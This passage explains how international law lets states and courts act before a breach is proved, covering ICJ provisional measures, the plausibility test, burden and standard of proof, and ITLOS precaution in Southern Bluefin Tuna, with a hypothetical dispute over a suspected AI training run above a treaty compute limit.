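# Acting before proof in international law: provisional measures, precaution, countermeasures and anticipatory self-defence

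## What must normally be proved, and the example used throughout

International law is the set of rules that states must follow in dealing with one another. It has no police force, and no court has automatic power over every state, so states largely enforce the rules themselves. One state complains that another has broken a rule, sets out its evidence, and demands that the other stop and pay for the damage. Normally, the complaining state proves the breach before it takes any coercive action.

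Several doctrines allow action sooner. A court can order provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights while a case is pending. Under the precautionary approach, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. A state may answer another's wrongful act with countermeasures (non-forcible breaches of its own obligations), plead necessity, or suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously violated. Some states claim a right of anticipatory self-defence, the use of force against an armed attack that has not begun but is said to be imminent. The UN Security Council can act on a threat to the peace without waiting for a court ruling. How far each doctrine departs from the normal rules depends on what a state must normally prove, to whom, and how convincingly.

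### Where obligations come from, and who answers for a company

Most obligations between states come from treaties or custom. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Customary law binds states generally, and it arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Custom forms slowly, so a new technology usually starts with little law of its own. For instance, no customary rule forbids a state to train a large AI model, so a ban would have to come from a treaty.

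A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its ministries, army and courts, but not automatically for that of a private company on its territory. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, set out the main exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is exercising governmental powers given to it by law, if the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating conduct as the state's. Neither state ownership of the company nor subsidies to it is enough by itself.

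The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, reads "control" narrowly. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court asked whether Serbia had effective control over the particular operations in which Bosnian Serb forces massacred the men and boys of Srebrenica. Serbia had paid, armed and supplied those forces for years, but the Court declined to attribute the massacre to Serbia because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia directed those operations.

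A treaty may avoid the need to prove attribution by obliging each party to stop private actors from doing something. The state then answers for its own failure to stop them. As the law firm Akin recounts in *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, though not for committing it. The duty to prevent arises once a state knows, or should normally have known, of a serious risk. A drafter who wants a treaty to cover companies' conduct will therefore usually include a duty to prevent, rather than rely on proof that a government gave the orders.

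### Why the Court needs consent

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, and joining the United Nations does not count as consent. States can consent in several ways. They may agree to send a particular dispute to the Court after it has arisen. They may have made standing declarations accepting its jurisdiction, as fewer than half of UN members have done. Or they may both have joined a treaty with a compromissory clause, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty.

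Recent genocide cases have used the third route. In its 2022 ruling on preliminary objections in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the ICJ based its jurisdiction on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which both states had joined. The Gambia, a small West African country, had suffered no injury itself, but the Court accepted that every party to the Convention has an interest in seeing the others comply. Keitner (2026), in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, places the case in what some see as a wave of "public interest" litigation under multilateral treaties. A clause like Article IX covers only disputes about its own treaty, so a state with a broader grievance has to fit it into that treaty's terms.

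At the merits stage, the Court decides whether a state broke the law, and its judgment is final. Under Article 59 of the Court's Statute, the judgment binds only the parties and only for that case, although Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* notes that its reasoning can persuade judges in later cases.

### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact is not established. Before the ICJ, the state that asserts a fact must prove it, and for most purposes that state is the claimant. The respondent may stay silent. Just Security, a legal commentary site, described this as a tactical choice in Myanmar's case, because a respondent has no legal duty to disprove a report against it, but leaving the report unanswered raises the risk that the judges will believe it.

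Separately, the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. Neither the Court's Statute nor its Rules set this standard, so the judges have developed it case by case.

The Court developed much of its approach to proof in *Corfu Channel* (1949), its first contentious case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. One of its theories, based mainly on the testimony of a former Yugoslav naval officer, was that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's collusion. The judges rejected this theory because they held that so grave a charge required a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached. They treated what the officer had heard from others as only allegation.

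Britain won on a lesser charge, that Albania must have known of the minefield and had failed to warn approaching ships. The Court held that Albania's control over its waters did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof onto Albania. But exclusive control often leaves the injured state without direct evidence, so that state may rely more liberally on inferences and circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The Court found this standard met because Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts whom the Court appointed concluded that lookouts on the coast must have noticed anyone laying mines there.

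The case also shows that the most direct way for a state to confirm its suspicion may be unlawful. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The Court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty and that the need for evidence did not excuse the violation, but it did not exclude the evidence recovered in the sweep.

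In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court developed the remark about grave charges into a graded standard. It required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide and of its attribution to a state. For breaches of the duties to prevent and punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. A pattern of conduct could prove genocidal intent only if it could point to no other intent. The case also showed the Court's limited power to obtain evidence. Bosnia wanted unredacted minutes of the defence council in Belgrade, but the judges declined to call for them. Even when the Court does ask for documents, Article 49 of its Statute provides only that it shall formally note a refusal.

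Many observers doubted that any claimant could meet this standard for the commission of genocide. Before the judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Opinio Juris (2026) described the ICJ's approach as "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare". In that judgment, delivered on 19 November 2026, the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017.

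The judges reached that conclusion without relaxing the formal test. Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), reads the judgment as reaffirming both the "fully conclusive" standard and the principle that more serious allegations require greater certainty. He considers the standard indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt, and thinks it would also apply to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Gambia bore the burden of proof throughout.

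What did the work was the handling of the evidence. The judges gave the burden and the standard one paragraph each and spent 49 on the weight that different kinds of evidence deserve. Three of their choices matter for any case about hidden conduct:

- Myanmar had kept investigators out and held much of the relevant information. On matters largely or exclusively within its knowledge, the Court therefore drew inferences more freely, as it had in *Corfu Channel*. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) stresses that this did not oblige Myanmar to disprove the charge.
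- Independent fact-finders counted for a good deal. A UN mission had worked to a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", and the Court still found its factual reports generally reliable because its methods were rigorous and it had corroborated its findings. The judges gave no weight to outsiders' legal conclusions.
- The Court read reports, witness accounts and satellite imagery together. Akin finds this consistent with *DRC v. Uganda* (2005), where the judges treated evidence from a single source, or evidence that a party had prepared for the litigation, with caution.

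The six dissenters objected to the last of these. In their view, the majority had lowered the threshold by accumulating contextual material without excluding other reasonable explanations. Two changed votes would have reversed the outcome, so a future claimant with a circumstantial case cannot safely assume the same method will succeed.

Such proof also takes years. The Gambia filed its case in November 2019 and waited seven years for judgment. South Africa sued Israel over Gaza in December 2023, and the last written pleading in that case is due in May 2029, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026).

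### The example: a suspected training run

The facts that follow are invented, and no treaty of the kind they assume is in force. The limit in them comes from a real model treaty, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under that treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

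Their draft agreement measures the computing used in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. It has its own enforcement articles.

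In the example, State A and State B have both joined a treaty that takes over only the upper limit. Each party promises not to train a model above 10^24 FLOP and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. A compromissory clause sends disputes to the ICJ. A company in B runs a large data centre, and A suspects that it is training a model beyond the limit. A has three pieces of evidence:

- heat and power imagery, which indicates that the building is drawing electricity and giving off heat around the clock;
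- shipping records for 20,000 H100-class chips;
- the account of one defector, a former engineer at the site, who says that the chips are training a new model.

B replies that the chips only run existing models for customers. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same chips as training and also draws a lot of power.

Suppose that each chip in such a cluster can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that a training run achieves 40% of that in practice. The whole cluster then performs 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Dividing the totals by that rate gives the times below, which show how quickly the cluster could break the limit.

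| Training total | Time needed | Position relative to the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | about 21 minutes | monitoring would begin |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 35 hours | the prohibition begins |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 14.5 days | ten times the limit |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 145 days | a hundred times the limit |

The result does not depend much on the assumptions. With a quarter of the chips, the company would still pass 10^24 FLOP in under six days. With 16 chips, it would need about five years, which helps explain why the draft agreement counts chips as well as FLOP. If the treaty in the example had contained the 16-chip rule and the hardware stood outside a monitored facility, A could have pointed to the hardware and would not have needed to prove what the chips were computing.

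The short time also creates a legal problem. For roughly the first 35 hours, the company has not breached the limit, however clear its intentions. An hour later it has, and it could then return the chips to ordinary work. The building would still be warm and would look the same as before.

Two variants keep the facts but change the legal setting. In the first, B never joined the treaty, so the limit does not bind B, and even perfect proof of the training run would not establish a breach of it. A could instead rely on another holding of *Corfu Channel*, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, but A would have to identify a right of its own that the training infringes. In the second, B is a party and bound by the limit, but no court has jurisdiction to decide whether B has breached the limit, because the treaty has no compromissory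 clause and B has not consented to jurisdiction in any other way. A must therefore judge for itself and bear the risk of being wrong.

In the main version of the example, A can sue, but on its present evidence it would probably lose. Because the treaty imposes a duty to prevent, A would not have to attribute the company's conduct to B. The shipping records are good evidence of capacity, and the imagery is good evidence of activity, but both fit B's explanation as well as A's. Only the defector's testimony distinguishes training from inference, and he is a single source produced by A itself. The weight of his testimony would depend heavily on whether he saw the training job or only heard colleagues talk about it. In *Corfu Channel* the judges could find no plausible way for Albania's lookouts to have missed the minelaying, whereas here an innocent explanation is easy to find because many large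 data centres run existing models.

If B refused to show usage logs or admit inspectors, the Court could draw inferences from the missing evidence, though B would still not have to clear itself. The standard of proof is harder to predict, because the Court has never ruled on a treaty like this. The more A insists that the run endangers everyone, the more serious its accusation becomes, and the more certainty the judges may require.

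If A lost, it would ordinarily pay only its own legal costs, because each side before the ICJ does so unless the judges decide otherwise. If A won, the court could order an end to the breach and reparation. But during a case as long as The Gambia's, the cluster could perform some 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, about 1,800 times the limit.

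## Provisional measures of the International Court of Justice and the plausibility test

A case before the ICJ can last seven years, and by the end there may be nothing left for the claimant to protect. The Court may therefore order provisional measures under Article 41 of its Statute. The judges give such a request priority over all their other cases, usually hear the parties for a day or two, and rule without deciding whether anyone has broken the law.

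States now often request provisional measures. In *The LaGrand effect*, Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026) found at least one request in 60 of the 164 contentious cases filed between 1947 and 2024.

### The five conditions

Article 41 says only that the Court may act if "circumstances so require". The judges have turned this phrase into five conditions, and the requesting state must meet all of them.

The Court needs prima facie jurisdiction, meaning that the treaty clause or declaration on which the applicant relies must appear, at first sight, to cover the dispute. The judges make a final decision on jurisdiction later. The threshold is low, but Sudan failed to meet it after accusing the United Arab Emirates in March 2025 of complicity in genocide for arming a militia in Darfur. The UAE had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation excluding Article IX, which gives the Court jurisdiction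 over disputes under the Convention. On 5 May 2025 the judges refused Sudan's request for provisional measures by fourteen votes to two and struck out the case by nine votes to seven, without assessing Sudan's evidence.

The rights the applicant wants to protect must be plausible. This condition is the newest and most disputed, and it matters most for a state that acts on suspicion.

The measures requested must be linked to the rights claimed in the case. In 1990, for instance, Guinea-Bissau asked the Court to restrain Senegal's activities in waters that both states claimed. The Court refused because the case concerned the validity of an arbitral award and not the ownership of the waters.

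The applicant must also show a risk of irreparable prejudice, which means harm that reparation after a final judgment could not put right. Deaths are the clearest instance. (The Law of the Sea tribunal may also act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, as it did in *Southern Bluefin Tuna*.)

Finally, the request must be urgent, meaning that there is a real and imminent risk that the harm will occur before the Court gives its final decision. A respondent can sometimes remove the urgency with a promise. After Ecuadorian police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito in 2024, Ecuador undertook to protect the building and its contents. The Court treated the undertaking as binding and refused Mexico's request.

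For years the judges took the conditions in this order and stopped at the first one that the request failed to meet. Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025) finds that this changed in three recent refusals, in which the judges went straight to whichever condition they thought decisive. Judge Yusuf called this approach "unsound". It saves time, but a state refused this way learns little about whether it met the other conditions, and the Court may have to examine them from the beginning if the state asks again.

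### How LaGrand made orders binding

For most of the Court's history, it was unclear whether states had to obey its provisional measures. The ICJ avoided the question, and states often ignored its orders. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) lists examples of such violations from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993.

The answer came from the case of Karl and Walter LaGrand, German nationals whom an Arizona court had sentenced to death for a murder committed during an attempted bank robbery. The authorities had not told them that they could contact the German consulate, as a treaty on consular relations required. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany went to the ICJ on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed. On 3 March the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until the case ended, but Arizona executed him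 that day.

In *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001), the United States argued that the ICJ's provisional measures order had created no legal obligation. It relied on the English text of Article 41 of the Court's Statute, under which the Court may "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken". The equally authentic French text is closer to "must be taken". When two authentic texts of a treaty diverge, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best fits the treaty's purpose. The Statute exists so that the Court can settle disputes by binding decisions, and a party free to destroy the disputed right in the meantime could make the final decision worthless. The Court therefore concluded that provisional measures are binding too.

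The judges held, by thirteen votes to two, that the United States had breached the order. Germany had not asked for compensation. If it had, the judges said, they would have taken into account that the law had been unsettled and that Germany's late filing had left the American authorities little time.

### From binding orders to plausibility

In *LaGrand*, the Court held that provisional measures are binding, so an order could now take away a state's freedom of action on the basis of a claim that no court had tested. Seven judges who dissented from the 2008 order in *Georgia v. Russia* argued that, because orders are binding, the Court had to be more vigilant about whether the conditions for them were met.

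The argument had first come to a head two years earlier, in *Pulp Mills*. Argentina wanted to stop the construction of two pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank of a shared river. Uruguay replied that the Court could not protect rights whose legal basis was clearly inadequate. Argentina answered that the Court had never imposed such a condition. The judges refused the request on other grounds and left the point open. (They gave their final judgment on the mills in 2010.)

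Judge Abraham thought this a missed opportunity. In a separate opinion, he reasoned that orders since *LaGrand* restrict the respondent's sovereign rights, so the Court must have some reason to think the applicant's claim has substance. The Court would therefore have to look at the merits, if only briefly. He predicted that it would have to rule on the question sooner or later, but he did not settle how strong the claim had to be.

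The Court adopted the plausibility test in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2009), when it said it would protect only rights that were "at least plausible". Belgium wanted Senegal either to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, for torture or to extradite him, and it asked for an order keeping him in Senegal until the Court decided the case. Belgium met the test easily because its claim rested on a possible interpretation of the Convention against Torture. The Court still refused the order because Senegal had promised not to let Habré leave.

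Saengkrai and Yüksel examined whether the Court has become stricter since *LaGrand* by dividing every request into its separate items and comparing the periods before and after 2001. They found that the average number of items per case rose from 2.8 to 5.9, and that the share of cases with a request in which the Court ordered at least one measure rose from 39% to 67%. The judges had become more cautious mainly in disputes that involved neither armed hostilities nor an imminent threat to life, where the probability that they would refuse a given item rose by about 30 percentage points. They caution that this is a correlation, and that states which ask for more will be refused more often even if the judges do not change their criteria.

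### What has to be plausible?

*Belgium v. Senegal* left unclear whether the applicant must show only that the right may exist, or also that the respondent may be violating it. Lando (2018), in *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice*, calls the first requirement legal plausibility and the second factual plausibility. In his account, the Court began with legal plausibility and later added factual plausibility.

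Whether the plausibility test covers facts as well as law matters most to a state with a strong legal basis for its claim but little evidence. If legal plausibility is enough, the state can meet the test by pointing to a treaty article. If factual plausibility is also required, it must produce some evidence of a breach within days of filing, possibly while the respondent holds most of the relevant documents.

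Supporters of the stricter reading rely on Judge Abraham's concern for the respondent. Without some check on the facts, a state could restrain a rival merely by citing a treaty and alleging a breach. Beamguard, in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, favours Judge Bhandari's version, under which the right must have a basis in the treaty and its violation must be plausible on the facts. The objection is that judges then start assessing the merits after a short hearing and on an incomplete record, although they insist that their orders prejudge nothing.

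Judges who accept a factual test still disagree about how demanding it should be. In 2017 Judge Owada suggested a certainty of fifty per cent or less. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020), Judge ad hoc Kress asked whether exceptionally grave allegations call for a stricter test. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Plausibility test in the Recent Provisional Measures Orders* quotes his answer that the protective purpose of the measures may "point in the opposite direction". If he is right, an applicant for provisional measures may need less proof when the allegation is graver, because a wrongful refusal would do more damage. At the merits stage, a graver charge needs more convincing proof.

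The controversy reached the general public in January 2024, when the Court found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed in its case against Israel were plausible. Many newspapers reported that the judges had found genocide in Gaza plausible. Joan Donoghue, the Court's president at the time, later corrected this, telling the BBC that the judges had found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that this right was at real risk. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) criticises the Court for finding the standard satisfied in the Myanmar and Israel cases without an explicit finding on intent, the essence of the crime.

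The plausibility condition has rarely decided a case. Becker (2025), in *Recent developments in reliance upon third-party fact-finding*, found only one example of rights being held implausible, in part of Ukraine's 2017 request. In September 2025 the Court rejected a request from Equatorial Guinea on the same ground. Equatorial Guinea had tried to stop France from selling a Paris mansion that French courts had confiscated from the Equatorial Guinean vice-president. Verfassungsblog notes that the judges considered only plausibility, although both sides had argued at length about jurisdiction.

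### The evidence behind four rulings

In Ukraine v. Russia (2017), Ukraine accused Russia of financing terrorism through its support for separatists in eastern Ukraine, and of racial discrimination in Crimea. For the terrorism claims, it relied on reports by monitors from the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) documenting attacks on civilians. The treaty on terrorist financing covers only funds provided with the intention or knowledge that they will be used for terrorist acts. The judges found too little evidence of either and refused provisional measures on those claims. Becker points out that they did not explain whether they doubted the reports or thought the reports failed to show intention or knowledge.

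The Court granted measures on Crimea, relying on UN and OSCE reports about the decline of schooling in Ukrainian and the ban on the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars.

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020), The Gambia relied mainly on the work of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, which had found reasonable grounds to believe that "the factors allowing the inference of genocidal intent" were present. Myanmar asked the Court to wait for the country's own commission of inquiry. The day before the ruling, that commission reported war crimes but no genocide. The judges went ahead and ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, preserve evidence and report regularly on its compliance.

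When the judges first ruled on provisional measures in *South Africa v. Israel* (2024), no fact-finding body had completed a comparable inquiry. They drew on daily reports from the UN's humanitarian office, World Health Organization material, and statements by UN and Israeli officials. They ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and to allow in humanitarian aid, but did not order a ceasefire. At a hearing in May, Israel objected that UN staff had written such reports without access to Israeli information and sometimes from sources under Hamas influence. The judges then ordered a halt to the offensive in Rafah without answering that objection.

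In *Nicaragua v. Germany* (2024), Nicaragua asked the Court to order Germany to stop military aid to Israel. It cited UN reports about conditions in Gaza, but relied largely on news articles for evidence of Germany's own conduct. The judges accepted Germany's statements that its arms exports to Israel had fallen steeply and that German law contained adequate safeguards. They refused the request.

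The states that obtained orders could rely on independent observers, usually from the UN. The observers' findings did not need to meet the standard of proof that applies at the merits stage, and the judges rarely examined their methods. Becker sums up the approach as "Accept the facts now, ask questions later". He thinks it is defensible where lives are at risk, but warns that a report that later proves wrong would damage the Court's credibility.

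The 2017 case shows that a plausible claim can later fail for lack of proof. In its judgment of January 2024, the Court upheld the complaint about Ukrainian-language schooling but rejected the one about the ban on the Mejlis, because Ukraine had not proved that the ban was racial discrimination.

### An order against force based on an unproven accusation

On 24 February 2022 Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. President Putin said that one aim was to protect people in the Donbas from genocide by the Ukrainian government. Two days later Ukraine brought a second case, this time under the Genocide Convention.

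The claim was unusual because Ukraine accused Russia of falsely alleging genocide as a pretext for war, not of committing genocide. Ukraine framed the case this way because both states had accepted the compromissory clause of the Genocide Convention, whereas neither the UN Charter nor customary law gave the Court jurisdiction over the invasion itself. Russia did not attend the hearing but argued in a letter that it was acting in self-defence under the Charter and that the Convention was therefore irrelevant.

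The Court ruled on 16 March that it had prima facie jurisdiction, because Russian officials had repeatedly accused Ukraine of genocide and Ukraine had denied it. On plausibility, the judges said they had seen no evidence to substantiate the accusation. They added that a state may act to prevent genocide only in good faith and within the limits of international law, and they doubted that the Convention authorised one state to use force on another's territory for that purpose. Ukraine therefore had a plausible right not to be attacked on this ground. As evidence of a risk of irreparable harm, the judges cited a UN General Assembly resolution that expressed grave concern about reported attacks on homes, schools and hospitals.

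The Court voted thirteen to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. It also ordered Russia to ensure that armed groups it directed or supported did nothing to further those operations, but Russia continued the war.

This order bears directly on the use of force on suspicion. Russia claimed to be preventing a grave crime, and the lack of evidence for that crime counted against Russia, although Ukraine was the applicant. But the judges said only that a right to use force under the Convention was "doubtful". They did not decide whether such a right exists, and they have not returned to the question.

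On 2 February 2024, the Court ruled on Russia's objections and found that it had no jurisdiction over much of the case. The judges reasoned that even if Russia had accused Ukraine of genocide in bad faith and used the accusation as a pretext for an invasion, this would not in itself violate the Genocide Convention. Whether the invasion was lawful depended on other rules, which Article IX of the Convention did not allow the Court to apply. Only Ukraine's request for a declaration that it had not committed genocide in the Donbas remained.

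The Court thus ordered a state to stop a war, then found almost two years later that it had no jurisdiction over the claim behind the order. Beamguard argues that this exposed the Court to the charge that states use provisional measures as a political weapon. The criticism has some merit, but a test applied within 18 days will sometimes give a different answer from one applied after two years of argument. A stricter test would have avoided the embarrassment, but it could also have prevented the Court from ordering any measures in the first weeks of the invasion. It is not clear whether the order of March 2022 remained in force after the later ruling.

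### How fast the Court acts, and whether states obey

The Court can act within a day, but it rarely does so.

| Case | Request | Ruling | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 |
| Ukraine v. Russia (genocide) | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 |
| South Africa v. Israel (first request) | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 |
| Nicaragua v. Germany | 1 March 2024 | 30 April 2024 | 60 |
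| Sudan v. UAE | 5 March 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 61 |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 |
| Ukraine v. Russia (terrorism financing and discrimination) | 16 January 2017 | 19 April 2017 | 93 |
| Canada and the Netherlands v. Syria (torture) | 8 June 2023 | 16 November 2023 | 161 |

In *LaGrand* the Court issued its order within a day of the request by not holding a hearing. While a request is pending, the Court's President can write to the parties and urge them to do nothing that would make an order useless. President Donoghue sent Russia such a letter on 1 March 2022, three days after Ukraine filed its request.

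Compliance is poor. Beamguard reports that states have obeyed about half of the orders since *LaGrand*, and that the rate is falling. Such figures are rough, because people can disagree about what counts as complying with an instruction to "take all measures within its power".

The Court has few ways to make states comply with its orders. Since 2020 a committee of three judges can monitor how states carry out an order, and under a rule in force since February 2026 the Court normally publishes the states' reports. The UN Charter allows the Security Council to enforce the Court's judgments, but in *LaGrand* the Court left open whether that provision covers provisional orders. The Council can also hinder the Court, as *Lockerbie* showed in 1992. Even final judgments may need the Council's help to be enforced. In November 2026 Myanmar rejected the ruling that it had committed genocide, and France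 called for a Council meeting, according to The Times of Israel's *France calls for UN Security Council action* (2026).

Disobeying an order does have legal consequences. In January 2024 the Court held that Russia had violated the 2017 order by keeping the ban on the Mejlis, although Ukraine had failed to prove that the ban was discriminatory. The duty to obey the order existed independently of the treaty. Saengkrai and Yüksel see this as a new incentive to ask for orders, because an applicant that shows a plausible right and obtains an order can win a finding of responsibility if the respondent ignores it, without proving the original claim. So far the consequences have been limited. The Court has usually treated a declaration of the breach as sufficient, and in 2015 it refused to make Nicaragua pay the legal costs that its disobedience had caused Costa Rica.

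An applicant that obtains an order and then loses the case risks even less. The Court has never penalised such an applicant, and it is unclear whether the respondent could claim compensation for what it gave up while the order was in force. That period can be long. Israel objected to the Court's jurisdiction only in March 2026, more than two years after the first order against it. allAfrica's *Presidency Notes Latest ICJ Order in South Africa's Genocide Case Against Israel* reports South Africa's position that all three of the orders it obtained remain binding.

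### The example: logs, inspectors and a pause

On the day it sues, State A asks the Court to order State B to preserve the data centre's usage logs, admit inspectors and pause the suspected training run.

A should easily establish prima facie jurisdiction under the treaty's compromissory clause, provided it has already put its accusation to B and B has denied it. If B never joined the treaty, or the treaty has no such clause, the request fails at once. A could then, like Sudan, present alarming evidence that the Court never considers.

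A's right is legally plausible, since B has promised to prevent training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but A's factual case is weaker. A has one advantage over Ukraine in 2017, because the limit applies regardless of what the company intends. But A has no equivalent of the UN reports that supported The Gambia and South Africa, and only its defector's account points to training. This evidence may be enough if the judges follow Judge Owada's approach, but may not be if they treat B's denial as they treated Germany's.

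A and B can also dispute the harm. A can argue that the company could copy a finished model and hide the copies, so that no later judgment could undo the training. B can reply that a company can delete a model and that crossing a numerical limit injures nobody. The dispute involves no armed hostilities, so unless A can show a threat to life, it is among the cases in which the judges have become markedly less willing to grant requests.

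The three measures would probably fare differently:

- **Preserving the logs** is the easiest to obtain. The Court ordered Myanmar and Syria to preserve evidence, and the burden on B would be slight.
- **Admitting inspectors** is harder, because the treaty in the example gives A no right of inspection. The Court did order Israel in May 2024 to admit UN investigators to Gaza, so a request for neutral experts would stand a better chance than one for A's own officials.
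- **Pausing the run** would probably succeed only in a narrow form, such as an order to B to ensure that no training run in the building exceeds the limit. B might avoid even this by promising the same thing to the Court, as Ecuador did.

Timing is the greater obstacle. If the run began when A filed, an order as fast as the one in *LaGrand* would arrive just before the run reached the limit, since the cluster performs about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. But Walter LaGrand's execution had a fixed, public date, whereas A can only infer that a run is under way. The Court took 18 days to rule on Ukraine's request in 2022, and in that time the run would reach about twelve times the limit. After 28 days it would reach about nineteen times the limit.

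An order would therefore probably come too late to prevent the breach, although it could still stop a longer run. At present A must show what the chips were computing. If the Court ordered B to keep the logs, A could win a finding against B by showing that the logs were missing. That finding would establish that B had breached the order, but not that the company had exceeded the limit.

If A's suspicion was wrong, B's losses would depend on the wording of the order. A ban on training above the limit would cost B almost nothing if the chips really run existing models for customers. An order to shut down the building would cost B's company about $960,000 a day if the chips rent for two dollars an hour each, and no established rule would oblige A to repay the money.

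## Precaution in provisional measures of the Law of the Sea tribunal

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court of 21 judges in Hamburg, hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the main treaty on the use of the oceans. Like the ICJ, it can order provisional measures, but Article 290 of the Convention gives it wider grounds. In 1999 the judges used this power to limit fishing for an endangered tuna, although they admitted they could not tell which side's scientists were right.

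### What Article 290 allows

States that join the Convention accept in advance that another party may take most disputes about it to a court or arbitration. *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (Churchill, 2008) lists four forums, including the ICJ, ITLOS and an arbitral tribunal set up under Annex VII of the Convention. States that have not chosen a forum go to Annex VII arbitration by default. But appointing the arbitrators can take months, and nobody can protect either side in the meantime.

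Article 290(5) lets a state seek provisional measures before its arbitral tribunal has been formed. A state that has started an arbitration first asks its opponent to agree on a court that can order the measures. If they have not agreed after two weeks, the state may ask ITLOS to order them. ITLOS can do so only if it finds that the future tribunal would have prima facie jurisdiction and that the situation is too urgent to wait for that tribunal. Once the arbitrators take office, they can modify, revoke or affirm those measures.

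Article 290(1) allows a court to prescribe the provisional measures it considers appropriate to preserve the parties' rights "or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute, by contrast, mentions only the parties' rights. The Convention also requires states to comply promptly with the measures, so ITLOS, unlike the ICJ in *LaGrand*, never had to settle whether its orders are binding.

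### Southern Bluefin Tuna: an agreed decline and disputed science

Australia, Japan and New Zealand fished for southern bluefin tuna under a 1993 convention. A joint commission set a total catch and gave each country a quota. In 1998 Japan began an experimental fishing programme without the agreement of the other two. It planned to follow this pilot with annual programmes in 1999, 2000 and 2001.

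In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Australia and New Zealand asked ITLOS to stop Japan's experimental fishing. They had started arbitration on 15 July and went to ITLOS on 30 July, after the required two-week wait. They argued that Japan was exceeding its quota and had breached its duties to conserve the stock and to cooperate with them. Japan replied that the dispute was scientific, not legal, and that in any case it fell under the 1993 southern bluefin tuna convention, which has its own disputes clause. ITLOS found that the parties also disagreed about law, and that the arbitral tribunal would have prima facie jurisdiction.

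All three states accepted that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history. Australia and New Zealand said the experiment's extra catch could endanger the stock's existence. Japan said it posed no further threat, and that without the experiment nobody could reliably assess how well the stock might recover. *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing* (1999) lists the points on which eminent scientists also contradicted one another, including the future number of breeding fish, the death rate among young fish and the design of the experiment.

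The Tribunal heard the parties for three days and ruled a week later. It reasoned that conserving living resources is part of protecting the marine environment, so damage to a fish stock can count as environmental harm. It said that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock. The Tribunal did not decide which scientists were right, saying it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but it found that measures were urgently needed to preserve the parties' rights and avert further deterioration of the stock.

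The judges voted eighteen to four to hold each state to its last agreed quota: 5,265 tonnes a year for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand. Japan had to count its 1999 experimental catch against its quota. The judges also voted twenty to two to bar further experimental fishing unless the other parties agreed to it or the catch stayed within the quota.

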